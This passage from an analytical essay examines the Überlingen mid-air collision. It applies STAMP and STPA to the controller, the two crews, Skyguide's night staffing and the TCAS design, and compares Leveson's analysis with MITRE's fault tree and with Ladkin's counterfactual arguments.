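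| Tupolev's crew | Follow air traffic control and avoid collisions | Continue to descend after an RA to climb, and descend through the level they were meant to hold | Trust that the air traffic controller has the full picture; do not consider that the Boeing has probably received the opposite RA | They have already begun to descend, his instruction is urgent, and their manual gives air traffic control priority |
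| Boeing's crew | Follow RAs and report them | Descend, and then descend faster, while the Tupolev is also descending | Do not know that the Tupolev's crew are acting against their RA | Their training and manuals tell them to follow the RA, and they have no better information |
| Skyguide's management | Staff the workstations and control the risks of technical work | Allow one person to work alone at night; allow major technical work without a risk assessment or extra staff | Treat the night arrangement as safe enough; assume that the technical planning is sufficient | Staff are scarce, night traffic is light, and the arrangement has existed for years |
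| Regulators | Oversee Skyguide; issue clear rules on RAs | The Swiss office does not settle its concern about lone working before the accident; ICAO leaves pilots free to choose between an RA and an instruction | The Swiss office's concern is about a daytime procedure; ICAO relies on pilots' judgement and on timely radio reports | Skyguide argues that lone working is common abroad; pilots traditionally have the final decision |

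Investigators interviewed the air traffic controller four times, and the voice recorders preserved remarks that show some of what the crews believed. The beliefs listed for managers and regulators are inferences from what they did and wrote, so the last two rows are the least certain.

#### The air traffic controller

The air traffic controller could have foreseen the conflict, because he had cleared the Boeing to climb to FL 360 and the Tupolev's crew had reported the same level. To resolve it, he only needed to bring forward a descent already planned for the Tupolev. Its control strip showed a descent to FL 350 after the Trasadingen radio beacon, which the aircraft was due to pass at 21:42.

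His process model was also out of date about his equipment and the people around him. He did not know that the visual alert was missing, and most of the Zurich controllers whom the investigators interviewed also did not fully know what fallback mode took away. The company did not train them in it regularly or give them a suitable guide to it. Neither of the two controllers on duty had read the notices about the night's work that were available in the briefing room, but the BFU considers that this made no difference, because the notices did not explain how the work would affect the equipment.

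The controller also did not know about a third telephone system listed in the emergency manual, a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk. One of the assistants knew about it but did not mention it. The controller tried another number for Friedrichshafen, discussed passing a message through Munich, and finally decided to ask the Airbus crew to call the airport themselves.

The controller believed he could cope with the work. To call his colleague back, he would have had to telephone the lounge and interrupt the colleague's rest, which the BFU expects would have been a psychological barrier. He had never had training in human error or in managing a team's workload. On an ordinary night, a controller working alone was more at risk of losing attention because he had too little work, so experience had not prepared him to recognise that he was overloaded.

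One flaw in the controller's process model appeared after his second instruction, when he saw the Tupolev descending and considered the conflict resolved. The radar label was correct, but it strengthened a false belief, because the conflict was resolved only if the Boeing stayed level, as it had been when he gave the first instruction.

#### The two crews

The problem for the Tupolev's crew was judging what the RA meant and how much authority it had. Missing information about the RA does not explain their decision, because they had received both orders and their TCAS instrument showed a red arc marking the vertical speeds to avoid. The BFU assumes that the needle stayed within this arc from the RA until the collision.

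The BFU gives three possible reasons for the instructor's decision and does not choose between them:

- he had high expectations of air traffic control and was not inclined to question Zurich;
- he doubted that an RA allowed him to depart from an instruction;
- he did not know TCAS well enough to realise that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite RA.

A clear precedence rule would address the second reason, and better training would address the third. The first would be harder to change, because pilots have to trust air traffic control for the rest of the system to work.

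The sequence of the orders probably mattered too. The crew had been watching the Boeing on their display and expected to have to manoeuvre. The air traffic controller's instruction met this expectation and settled their uncertainty. The BFU assumes they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

The cockpit had its own control structure. The commander, copilot, navigator and flight engineer usually flew together, and the copilot was normally next in authority after the commander. With the instructor in charge, the copilot had no assigned role, and so had little standing to make what was the clearest objection. The navigator said the Boeing would pass beneath them at about the time the controller was reporting it at FL 360. The crew thus had at least two incompatible accounts of the Boeing's position, and nobody reconciled them.

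The descent also lasted too long, which is the fourth type of unsafe control action. The instructor was searching the wrong part of the sky and did not warn the commander that they were approaching FL 350. The aircraft collided about 100 feet below that level. Levelling off on time would not necessarily have produced a safe miss, because the Boeing was descending through almost the same height.

The Boeing's row shows most clearly that STAMP's terms do not assign fault. The Boeing's descent was an unsafe control action because the Tupolev was also descending, even though its crew did what their manuals and training required. Their company's manual allowed pilots to disregard an RA only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that no change of path was necessary. At night, they could not be certain. An analyst therefore has to look beyond the Boeing crew for a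 remedy, to the Tupolev crew's response, the TCAS logic or the feedback between aircraft and ground.

#### Tasks that belonged to nobody

The controller and the collision-avoidance system gave one crew conflicting instructions. Several people on the ground could have controlled the risks of the technical work, but each had reason to think that this was someone else's job.

The supervisor who left at about 21:00 told the controllers only in general terms that there would be technical work. He thought the system manager was responsible for the details. The system manager briefed them but did not explain which functions the radar would lose. The technical staff did not know that nobody had arranged additional safety measures, and seemed unaware of how much the work added to the controller's workload. Zurich's manual required someone to tell neighbouring centres when the main telephones were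 off, but did not assign the task to anyone.

The assistants were closest to the air traffic controller. At least one sensed that he was annoyed with the technicians, but neither asked whether he needed qualified help. Assistants told investigators that they avoided commenting on operational matters because some controllers saw such comments as overstepping their role. In a control structure, this is a missing feedback path, because people who could see the strain had no accepted way to report it.

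These gaps explain why having so many people in the room gave little protection. Five or six technicians, a coordinator from management, a second system manager and an assistant were there for at least part of the time. None of them had the task of monitoring the combined effect of the disruptions on the one controller separating aircraft.

### How single-staffed nights became normal

System dynamics describes change over time with stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, and flows are the rates that change it. Zurich's supply of air traffic controllers is a stock:

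staff next year = staff this year + newly qualified staff − departures

In a reinforcing loop, a change leads through several steps to more of the same change. In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that limits it. The loops below are again illustrative, and the official report supports some of their links more strongly than others.

Skyguide had difficulty recruiting and keeping air traffic controllers. It could not easily hire them elsewhere because Europe had a shortage of controllers, which Eurocontrol put at about 12%. Training new ones was slow. The controller on duty at the time of the collision trained in Copenhagen from January 1991 to 1994. At that pace, new recruits would not ease a staff shortage for about three years.

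Changing the roster was quicker. Cutting the night shift from three people to two reduced the number of individual shifts needed each year from 1,095 to 730, freeing 365. Because the long break continued, the number of people at the workstations fell by half, from two to one, for much of the night.

The practice could then sustain itself:

1. Skyguide has too few air traffic controllers, so it schedules two for the night.
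2. One of them takes the customary long break, and the other works alone.
3. Traffic is light, and most nights pass without trouble.
4. Quiet nights make the arrangement look safe, and the long break makes the shift more comfortable.
5. There is little pressure to schedule a third person, so the roster of two remains and scarce staff go elsewhere.

The BFU documents the shortage, the unofficial break and how comfortable the arrangement was. The effect of quiet nights on managers' confidence is an inference, but it fits the fact that they knew about the practice and tolerated it for years.

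When serious trouble is rare, managers could see hundreds of quiet nights and learn very little about how well lone working would hold up on a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that lone working led to a serious conflict on one night in 2,000, independently of other nights. The chance of a year without one would be (1 − 1/2,000)^365, or about 83%, and the chance of five such years in a row would be about 40%.

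A second reinforcing loop may have worsened the staff shortage. Skyguide had planned refresher courses every six months but held them only once a year because it had too few staff. The shortage also lowered morale, and air traffic controllers saw it as a lack of support from the company. If this led some to leave or discouraged applicants, the shortage would have grown. The BFU reports the low morale but does not show that it caused departures.

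#### Why nothing corrected the practice

The Zurich control centre should have had a balancing loop, in which signs of danger led to more staff or tighter limits on controllers working alone. It had several opportunities to start one.

The first was an independent audit in December 2000. The auditors found no critical safety problem arising from a breach of the rules, and most of the problems from the previous audit had been solved. The roster listed two air traffic controllers for the night shift, so auditors who compared it with the rules could miss what happened after one controller left the room.

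The company changed its legal form in January 2001. The state no longer funded it, and it had to justify its economic performance while building a new safety organisation. Another warning came in May 2001, when the same air traffic controller had a loss of separation. He recognised the conflict but misjudged the separation he needed, and nobody was there to check his decision. The company saw this as an isolated incident in a good career and did not record what it discussed with him afterwards. The incident also showed the value of the conflict alert.

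Regulators looked only at daytime lone working. Zurich had a written procedure for it, which required that the supervisor check the traffic load frequently and that help be available in time. After two incidents under this procedure, the Swiss accident investigators and the Federal Office of Civil Aviation raised concerns. Skyguide replied that the practice was common in Europe and elsewhere. Nobody carried out an objective risk assessment, and the parties were still discussing the matter when the aircraft collided.

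The night arrangement did not meet the conditions of this procedure, because no supervisor was watching and the second air traffic controller was resting out of earshot. Unlike the daytime version, it was undocumented, so regulators had no written limits to question.

Staff could also have provided information through Skyguide's internal scheme for reporting safety incidents, but some air traffic controllers suspected that managers would use reports to punish them. The scheme therefore did not work as a confidential source of information about errors.

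The safety policy of October 2001 came too late to change an established practice. Skyguide developed its own risk-management expertise instead of bringing it in from outside, which caused a delay. Managers also did not provide adequate resources for the new systems.

Better feedback alone would not have been enough, because Skyguide's managers and quality-assurance staff already knew that one person worked alone at night. They lacked a process that obliged someone to assess this and act on it, and adding staff at night would have meant fewer people elsewhere on the roster. The air traffic controller, by contrast, would have had every reason to act on an RA but received no information about it.

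### Comparison with the official causes

All five causes on the BFU's list are in the reconstruction. The late instruction and the Tupolev's continued descent are classified as unsafe control actions. The contradictory TCAS rules are in the regulators' row, and the two staffing causes are in management's. For these five causes, STAMP mostly puts the investigators' existing findings into a common vocabulary.

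The reconstruction gives more weight to the missing alert and the telephone failure, which the official list omits, because a STAMP analyst has to explain why the air traffic controller's process model was wrong. This improves on the list but is not necessarily an advantage of STAMP over other methods, since Johnson noticed the same omission using a different one.

The reconstruction also draws more attention to the Swiss regulator. In its official list of causes, the BFU blamed Skyguide's management for the staffing and mentioned national authorities only in connection with the rules on TCAS. Yet it addressed ten of its 19 recommendations to the regulator, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation, mostly asking it to ensure that Skyguide made changes. The investigators thus recognised the office's place in the control structure when they chose remedies, though they did not list a failure of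 oversight as a cause.

The feedback loop adds the most to the official account. The official list of causes does not explain why lone working was tolerated, and the facts that help explain it are spread across passages on recruitment, training, audits and safety management. Together, these facts show how the practice could continue without anyone deciding that one person was enough for all of Zurich's airspace.

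In July 2003 the BFU recommended that at least two air traffic controllers be on active duty at all times, with additional staff to cover breaks. This means at least three people per night, as Zurich had before it reduced night staffing. If the total number of staff stayed the same, the extra 365 shifts a year would have to come from daytime work, training or leave, so the minimum would protect the night shift but could move the shortage elsewhere. A later recommendation to review staffing levels and qualifications partly addresses this problem, but recruitment would still take years to help.

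Two weaknesses in the reconstruction could support further recommendations. Skyguide could have repaired the reporting scheme that its staff distrusted and made a named person responsible for warning neighbouring centres about telephone work. The official recommendations cover these points only in general terms, through better safety management and clearer responsibilities for maintenance. Investigators could have made both proposals without STAMP, because the supporting facts are in the official report.

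The method also has limitations. The table does not rank its entries, so the Boeing's crew, who followed the rules, take up as much space as the managers who tolerated lone working. An analyst could add rows for Karlsruhe, the technicians or the TCAS manufacturer, and the table gives no rule for when to stop. The column on context reduces hindsight bias, but analysts still judge what was reasonable knowing the outcome. The weakest link in the loop, between quiet nights and managers' confidence, rests on inference, which limits the loop's reliability. Testing that link would require staffing records, minutes of management meetings and interviews about why the third night position disappeared.

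## Leveson's hazard analysis of TCAS II, 2004

In the Überlingen collision, TCAS and the air traffic controller gave one crew opposite orders. Such a conflict is harder to find by studying the design of TCAS alone than to recognize after the accident. Leveson's *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) attempts to find it with STPA, the STAMP method for finding hazards in advance, and compares the results with an older analysis of the same system. The working paper has a copyright date of July 2003, a year after the collision, so Leveson knew about the accident. She refers to press accounts of it but does not cite the BFU's report.

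### From the hazard to unsafe control actions

The 2004 version of STPA used much the same steps as the later one. The analyst identified hazards, modeled the control structure, and then looked for unsafe control actions and their causes.

Leveson lists six hazards. TCAS could:

- cause or contribute to a near mid-air collision;
- cause or contribute to a controlled manoeuvre into the ground;
- cause or contribute to the pilot losing control of the aircraft;
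- interfere with other safety systems on board;
- interfere with the equipment of air traffic control, for example through its radio transmissions;
- interfere with a safety instruction from air traffic control, such as one to avoid bad weather.

Leveson analysed only the near mid-air collision hazard, to keep the example short. The MITRE study with which she compared her results had also analysed only this hazard. MITRE, a US research organisation, also developed the TCAS logic, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018). Her analysis left out interference with air traffic control's safety instructions, which can also result from conflicting orders. A crew that follows an RA may leave a path that a controller chose for a good reason.

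Leveson defines a near mid-air collision as a violation of minimum separation between two controlled aircraft, which is too broad for TCAS. At the altitude of the Überlingen flights, TCAS aims for 600 feet of vertical separation, while air traffic control must keep 1,000 feet. Two crews could therefore follow their RAs perfectly and still have what she counts as a near mid-air collision. Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, a review for Eurocontrol, defines it much more narrowly, as less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than about 500 feet horizontally. The choice of definition would affect any estimate of how often dangerous actions lead to the hazard, though it matters little for a list of those actions.

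In Leveson's control structure, the air traffic controller and TCAS both direct the pilots. To match MITRE's study, she left out the managers and regulators above them, though she considered them important. The analysis therefore could not reveal a problem such as Zurich's night staffing.

For TCAS, she lists four unsafe control actions and turns each into a constraint:

| Unsafe control action | Constraint |
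|---|---|
| Two aircraft are on course for a near collision, and TCAS issues no RA that avoids it | TCAS must issue RAs that avoid near collisions |
| Two aircraft are close, and TCAS issues an RA that reduces their vertical separation | RAs must not reduce vertical separation |
| TCAS issues the RA too late | The RA must leave the pilot enough time to avoid the near collision |
| TCAS removes the RA too soon | The RA must remain until the danger is over |

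Designers can build to the constraints and test against them. The constraints also show what designers still need to find out. For the timing constraint, Leveson writes that a human factors study should determine exactly how much time a pilot needs.

She lists five unsafe control actions for the pilot:

- taking no action to avoid a near collision;
- taking an action that does not avoid it;
- taking an action that causes a near collision that would not otherwise have happened;
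- taking the right action too late;
- starting the right action but stopping too soon.

Leveson says that analysts identify similar actions for every other component, but she doesn't list them for the air traffic controller. Such a list would have to include an instruction that opposes an RA.

Short entries like these cannot distinguish a safe descent from a fatal one if they leave out the other aircraft's movement. In the Überlingen collision, either crew's descent would have been safe if the other aircraft had stayed level. The two descents count as actions that did not avoid the near collision only because they happened together. Leveson and Thomas later told analysts to state such circumstances in every entry. The same problem affects the entries for TCAS. Its order to the Boeing to descend faster reduced the vertical separation, although the BFU found no fault in the equipment.

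Leveson's 2004 list of types was also shorter than the one in her 2011 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, which added actions that come too early or in the wrong sequence, and actions that last too long.

### How the unsafe actions could arise

To look for causes, Leveson used a model of TCAS in SpecTRM-RL, a specification language that engineers can read and run as a simulation. The model sets out the logic of each decision in a table, where each row is a condition and each column is a combination of conditions. TCAS makes the decision if all the conditions in at least one column hold.

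An analyst can trace an unsafe action back through these tables. Suppose two aircraft are about to collide and TCAS issues no RA. The table for RAs includes the condition that neither aircraft is on the ground, so the analyst next examines how TCAS determines whether an aircraft is on the ground and what could make the result wrong.

In one of Leveson's examples, a pilot restarts TCAS in flight. She writes that TCAS issues no RAs below 500 feet, to avoid interfering with landings. If the altitude in its process model starts at zero, it will issue none until it receives an altimeter reading, even though no part has broken and the pilot may think it is fully working. Designers can avoid this by making "unknown" the starting value, so that the software does not treat a missing reading as a real one.

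People's process models can be wrong in similar ways. Leveson says that pilots need to know the state of their own aircraft, which other aircraft are threats, whether TCAS is working and which advisories are in force. The air traffic controller needs to know where aircraft are, where they are going and which of them are in conflict. An RA changes where an aircraft is going, so an air traffic controller who does not know about it can have a correct radar picture and still wrongly predict the aircraft's path.

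Leveson also examines three kinds of delay, which the Boeing's descent can illustrate:

- Dead time is the delay before a response begins. The Boeing's commander switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the RA.
- A time constant describes how slowly the controlled process changes. The Boeing took about 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent.
- A feedback delay occurs because sensors take readings only at intervals. Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and the descent became visible 28 seconds after the RA.

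Decision-makers can allow for delays by predicting what will happen next. The air traffic controller could not predict the Boeing's movements because he did not know about the TCAS advisory that had started its descent.

In her 2011 book, Leveson also lists the assumptions on which the design of TCAS depends. One is that the other aircraft will not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the RA. She notes that this assumption imposes constraints on pilots and air traffic control. At Überlingen, an air traffic controller ordered the Tupolev to descend, and its descent defeated the Boeing's RA. He could not ensure that his instructions were consistent with the assumption without knowing when an RA was in force.

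### Boundary areas and overlap areas

Poor coordination between decision-makers is one of the causes STPA analysts look for. Leveson distinguishes two places where it occurs, boundary areas and overlap areas. She takes these categories from Jacques Leplat, an accident researcher who wrote in 1987 that accidents are most likely in such areas.

A boundary area lies between parts of a system that different decision-makers control. Nobody may be sure who is in charge there, so typically nobody takes the necessary action. Leveson gives the example of a Milstar satellite lost because of wrong data on a software tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape because everyone assumed someone else was doing so. In another example, from the 2011 book, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments of a steelworks stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other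 to repair it.

In an overlap area, two decision-makers influence the same thing or must cooperate to achieve a function, so their orders can conflict. Leveson's example is an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. The pilot switched off his flight director, which guides the crew's flying, and assumed the copilot would do the same, but the copilot left his on. As a result, the aircraft entered a descent mode other than the one recommended for the approach, which contributed to the crash.

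Boundary problems and overlaps are not always easy to separate. In 2004, Leveson used the friendly-fire shootdown of two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq as an example of a boundary problem, but in 2011 she used it as an example of an overlap. In the later version, an officer thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only in the south, while an air traffic controller thought the officer was also tracking them in the north. This resembles a boundary problem, because the result was a missing action rather than two conflicting orders.

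Überlingen had both boundary and overlap problems. Zurich's manual did not assign anyone to warn neighbouring centres about the telephones, which was a boundary problem. The Tupolev's crew were in an overlap area because they received orders from both TCAS and the air traffic controller.

An analyst can find this overlap from the control structure alone, without knowing about the accident. Leveson concludes that two conflicting orders could lead to a near mid-air collision, and that the system's designers must resolve this potential conflict.

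In 2011 Leveson improves on the 2004 analysis by adding the airline as a third source of direction, since its procedures tell pilots how to respond to TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual contradicted itself on this point, so it did not settle the conflict between the controller and TCAS.

#### The duty to follow TCAS

Designers can resolve a conflict between a controller's instruction and a TCAS advisory with a rule that pilots must always follow TCAS. Leveson points out that under this rule, not following TCAS when the two conflict becomes another unsafe control action for the pilot.

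If a rule gives TCAS advisories precedence over the air traffic controller's instructions, a pilot who follows the controller when the two conflict departs from a procedure on which the other crew's safety depends. Without such a rule, the designers have left the choice to the pilot.

Analysts therefore have to examine why a pilot might not follow the rule. Pilots may misunderstand an RA, and Carpenter reports that some were still mistaking its direction in 2004. Leveson notes that an RA may require more than the aircraft can do. A crew may also have already begun the opposite manoeuvre, as the Tupolev's crew had. Training in the rule alone would not remove all of these causes, so the remedy might also include clearer announcements, better performance data for TCAS, or practice in reversing a manoeuvre.

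Leveson raises the possibility of having TCAS fly the manoeuvre itself, because pilots may stop following a resolution advisory too soon. Automation would prevent that mistake, but it would make the software more complicated, and the software could then end the manoeuvre too soon. She does not pursue the idea because she is analysing TCAS as it existed.

The rule also gives the air traffic controller no information, so even if every pilot intended to follow TCAS, the controller could unknowingly give an instruction that opposed an RA. The crew would then have to recognise the conflict and refuse the instruction within seconds.

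### Why air traffic controllers did not receive RAs

Leveson writes that the designers of TCAS knew there might be problems if air traffic controllers did not receive RAs, but chose this design for technical reasons. Her 2011 book says there was no practical way at the time to send RAs to the ground, so the designers relied on one pilot to report the RA by radio while the other carried it out immediately. Airlines would provide the procedures and training.

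This arrangement needed a second pilot ready to speak and a free radio frequency. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew at first had neither, so their report came too late to be of much use.

Using STPA, the designers could have treated the spoken report as feedback that might be missing, unclear or late. They could have compared the time needed for a report with the roughly 35 seconds left after an RA. Leveson argues that simulation and analysis would have let them investigate whether their decision was safe, but she presents no such simulation.

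Aviation authorities also wanted air traffic control to work independently of TCAS. Carpenter quotes ICAO texts from 1989 that required controllers to use the same procedures whether or not an aircraft carried ACAS. In his account, air traffic control must be safe enough without counting on ACAS, and ACAS must work when air traffic control fails. A controller who relied on TCAS would weaken the first layer of protection.

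The two layers are not fully independent in practice, because the same pilots receive orders from both. In her 2011 book, Leveson describes TCAS as an independent backup but acknowledges that air traffic control has an indirect role in its safety. Carpenter quotes a 2003 draft concept for air traffic management, which states that separation and collision avoidance, "although independent, must be compatible". Under the TCAS design, controllers had no reliable way to keep their instructions compatible with an RA.

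### The collision in Leveson's 2011 book

Leveson's description of the collision changed between the two works. In 2004 she wrote that the pilot had chosen the controller's "incorrect maneuver" over that of TCAS. In 2011 she wrote that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed air traffic control. The later description fits the BFU's findings better, because the controller's instruction to descend would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. It also explains more clearly why an overlap area is dangerous, since two orders that are safe separately can be fatal when combined.

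The book also draws on Wong's thesis to compare the communication links that should have existed around the air traffic controller with those that worked on the night of the collision. Leveson attributes the lost links to unsafe practices, maintenance work and unusual events. Other links were available, but the air traffic controller did not know about them. Even his radio contact with the aircraft was only partial, because he had to move between two workstations and only one person could speak on a frequency at a time. Leveson counts only one remaining complete feedback loop, between the two TCAS units, which could agree on directions but could not control the aircraft.

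Leveson counts the connection between the Tupolev's crew and their TCAS as broken because the crew ignored the RA. This is questionable, since the copilot's objection shows that the information had reached the crew, who disagreed about what to do with it. A clear precedence rule might have solved that problem, but better communication equipment would not have.

### The comparison with MITRE's fault tree

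A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works down to its possible causes. Causes joined by an "AND" gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one is enough at an "OR" gate. Analysts can also assign probabilities to the causes and use them to calculate the probability of the event at the top.

Leveson compared her analysis with a fault tree that MITRE had made for the FAA. She considered the fault tree the best she had seen for a complex system with a lot of software. It covers one hazard, a near mid-air collision, and has nearly 300 boxes. It includes errors by TCAS, pilots and air traffic controllers, but according to Leveson it omits the factors involved in the Überlingen collision.

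Like Leveson, MITRE's analysts had started by identifying wrong control actions by each component. She found that they listed fewer such actions and stopped looking for causes sooner. For example, one box describes a pilot whose action fails to avoid a near collision because of information on the traffic display. The analysts ended this branch with a note that the fault depended on human factors. An STPA analyst would then ask what information was missing, wrong or misleading, and why.

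Another branch of the tree ends with TCAS not issuing an "Advisory Not OK" message. Designers had replaced this message with reversals several years before TCAS was certified, so the tree was out of date. Leveson also criticises MITRE for not asking why the message might fail to appear, a question that applies equally to reversals.

Leveson believes STPA was more complete because its analysts follow set criteria, while people who build fault trees depend on their imagination. She also argues that conflicts between decision-makers are awkward to represent in a fault tree, which describes accidents as chains of events.

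A fault tree can include such a conflict, but its probabilities need care. Suppose, for illustration, that an air traffic controller's instruction opposes an RA in one encounter out of 100, and that crews overall fail to follow one RA in 20. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in one encounter out of 2,000:

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

Now suppose that half of all crews with an opposing instruction fail to follow the RA. The two events then occur together in one encounter out of 200, which is ten times as often:

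1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200

Analysts who treated the pilot's error as unrelated to the instruction would therefore greatly underestimate the danger, even if their fault tree included every relevant event.

Tree methods can also help analyze missing feedback. The British research company QinetiQ developed a "contingency tree" for Eurocontrol to estimate whether RA downlink would reduce the risk of collision. The tree's usefulness depends on accurate probabilities for its events.

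#### Hindsight and the age of the fault tree

Leveson warns that it would be unfair to put too much weight on the missing Überlingen factors, because she knew about the accident and hindsight may have influenced her. She defends STPA by saying that its analysts look specifically for coordination problems. This defence is reasonable, since Leplat had described overlap areas 15 years before the collision.

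The fault tree's age is another reason for caution. Leveson does not name the report that contains it, but two MITRE studies are likely candidates: the FAA's *System safety study of minimum TCAS II* (1984) and Lebron and Mulder's *System safety study of minimum TCAS II for instrument weather conditions* (1985). If the tree comes from either, MITRE's analysts made it years before the FAA required TCAS on larger airliners at the end of 1993.

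Leveson could draw on this later experience and also knew TCAS unusually well. For ten years, the FAA had evaluated changes to the system using a model she and her students built. The comparison therefore cannot separate the advantages of STPA from those of better information.

The conflict between RAs and controller instructions was known long before Überlingen. Carpenter reports that, before TCAS version 6.04a, two TCAS-equipped aircraft came close to each other about once a month because one pilot followed an RA and the other followed air traffic control. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the FAA made that version compulsory by December 1994 because of a possible danger in earlier versions.

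At first, people could attribute these encounters to pilots who did not follow their RAs. Carpenter says the problem seems to have been taken seriously only after theoretical analysis showed it could also occur when both pilots obeyed. An analyst in the mid-1990s could therefore have identified the conflict without hindsight from Überlingen. The aviation industry had also found it without STPA, so the greater difficulty was deciding what to do about it. Any investigators who attributed such an encounter to pilot error and looked no further missed the same questions that MITRE's analysts left open when they ended a branch at human factors.

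Other safety studies of TCAS concentrated on how many collisions it would prevent. They used a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with ACAS ÷ risk of collision without ACAS

Carpenter gives results from 0.01 to about 0.3, which mean that ACAS would reduce the risk by 70% to 99%. Researchers evaluating version 6.04a assumed that pilots responded accurately to RAs, which excludes what the Tupolev's crew did. Analysts can use STPA to identify that possibility, but not to determine whether TCAS prevents more collisions than it causes. Regulators need both kinds of analysis, because a system can greatly reduce overall risk and still have a dangerous conflict in its design.

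Leveson's comparison gives good reason to ask whether orders could conflict wherever two decision-makers direct the same component. It is weaker evidence for her broader claim that STPA is more complete than fault tree analysis. She gives examples of the differences but no full list of what each method found, and she was judging a method she had developed. A stronger test would give separate teams the same information about a system before any accident occurred.

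Leveson acknowledged in her 2011 book that few formal comparisons existed, and she did not include the MITRE tree among them. She described a study of an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft by engineers from Japan's space agency and MIT. Using STPA, the engineers found all the causes in the existing fault tree analysis, as well as others involving software and human error. They were not explaining a past accident, so the study largely avoids hindsight. It was not independent, however, because Leveson's university took part.

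## Rival and hybrid explanations, 2004 to 2013

Several researchers analysed the Überlingen collision with methods other than STAMP, or combined STAMP with another method. Their studies allow a fairer comparison than MITRE's fault tree does, because they all explain the same accident and draw on the BFU's report. They also contain the main criticisms of STAMP as an explanation of this accident.

### TCAS as a cause of the collision

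After the accident, many commentators said that TCAS had worked perfectly. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, argued that this was true only of the equipment. A TCAS unit cannot move an aircraft, so the system that prevents collisions must include the crews as well as the two units. A crew may have two parts that must agree, as in the Tupolev, where the pilot in command was not the pilot flying. Since one crew acted contrary to the design, the system as a whole did not work as intended.

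Ladkin then argued that the use of this system was a necessary cause of the collision. He applied the counterfactual test, which counts a factor as necessary if the accident would not have happened without it. His argument has six steps:

1. The Boeing's crew descended because their procedures told them to follow the RA.
2. Without the RA, they would have stayed at FL 360, the level that the air traffic controller had assigned.
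3. If they had stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed beneath them.
4. Their descent was entirely part of the collision-avoidance procedure, and nothing else contributed to it.
5. Their descent was therefore necessary for the collision.
6. The use of the collision-avoidance system was therefore also necessary for it.

The third step depends on how far the Tupolev had descended. Ladkin says that the aircraft collided a little more than 600 feet below FL 360, and he attributes this to calculations in the BFU's report. The BFU actually gives the altitude of the collision as 34,890 feet:

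36,000 − 34,890 = 1,110 feet

The lower figure probably comes from his own earlier work. In a technical note written the month after the accident, Ladkin (2002) placed the collision at FL 354, 600 feet below FL 360. The error does not damage his argument, because the correct figure nearly doubles the gap between the Tupolev and a Boeing that stayed level, which makes the third step safer than he thought.

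The argument is weaker where it moves from the Boeing's RA to a conclusion about the use of TCAS in general, because its second step removes only that RA. Without TCAS, the Tupolev's crew would not have watched the Boeing on their display for over a minute or received an order to climb. They would probably have descended at least as fast, since nothing would have opposed the controller's instruction. The conclusion therefore probably holds, but the argument needs this extra step.

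It also assumes that the controller would have spoken at the same moment. In *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (2013), Clancey, Linde and colleagues at NASA in effect tested this assumption with a computer simulation of the accident. They agreed with Ladkin that the collision would probably not have happened if the Boeing had received no RA. But when they switched off TCAS in an early version of their model, the aircraft still collided, because the simulated controller was too late in telling the Tupolev to descend. In other runs the Boeing received no RA and stayed level, and the controller's instruction prevented the collision. TCAS was thus a necessary cause given when the real controller spoke, but with a slower controller the aircraft could have collided without it.

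The counterfactual test also admits many causes. The controller's instruction passes it, since the BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would otherwise have followed TCAS. The delays to both flights also pass, although punctual departures would not be a sensible defence against mid-air collisions. The Tupolev had left 18 minutes late and the Boeing 6 minutes late, and Clancey and colleagues calculate that a difference of one minute for either aircraft would have prevented the collision.

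The test's results therefore depend on where an analyst starts. Chris Johnson used the same test in his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*. He charted the events and asked of each one whether the accident would have happened without it. His chart began in the control room at 17:50, when the night shift started, so he identified the maintenance work rather than TCAS. He later decided that 17:50 was too late to start, because the planning of the technical work also needed examining.

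A STAMP analyst could still benefit from the test, because the STAMP reconstruction of the accident lists flaws without showing whether each one made a difference. The controller's mistake about the Boeing's position shows why this matters.

### The phantom third aircraft

Ladkin gives great weight to the controller's slip in placing the Boeing at the Tupolev's two o'clock instead of ten o'clock. The Tupolev crew could already see the Boeing's lights on the left. According to Ladkin, the message made them believe there was a second aircraft on the right that their TCAS display did not show. He considers such slips common and usually harmless, but argues that this one could make the crew's decision to descend reasonable.

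To show this, he imagines a commander with perfect attention, memory and logic, who knows everything that has reached the cockpit and everything that follows from it. Ladkin calls this knowledge the "rational cognitive state". Such a commander could reason as follows:

- The air traffic controller can see the unknown aircraft and wants the Tupolev to descend, so that aircraft must be at the same level or above.
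- A climb could therefore lead to a collision with it.
- The crew can see the Boeing, and Germany's official flight information allows an exception to following an RA when the pilot can see the other aircraft.
- If the Tupolev has to fly towards one of the two, it is better to choose the one that the crew can see.

Ladkin adds that Russian rules required pilots to descend when they saw the other aircraft. These rules did not apply in Germany, but he thinks they may have made descending a habit. He concludes that descending was the only decision consistent with all the procedures the crew had to follow.

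The timing does not support this explanation. The controller gave the wrong position at 21:35:13, 17 seconds after the RA. By then the crew had started to descend, argued about it, and acknowledged his second instruction. Belief in a phantom aircraft could at most have discouraged them from changing their minds later. The cockpit recording does not fit a lasting belief in a third aircraft either. The navigator remarked at about the same moment that the Boeing would pass below them, and the copilot soon told the instructor that the traffic was on the left.

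Ladkin's reading of the rules has a gap too. The German exception applied only when a pilot could see the other aircraft and judged that no change of path was necessary. It could have justified staying level, but the same guidance told pilots never to manoeuvre against an RA. Ladkin includes this prohibition in his initial list of rules but omits it when he argues for the descent. He also accepts that the crew saw only lights, which showed neither distance nor height, so seeing the Boeing would have done little to help them avoid it.

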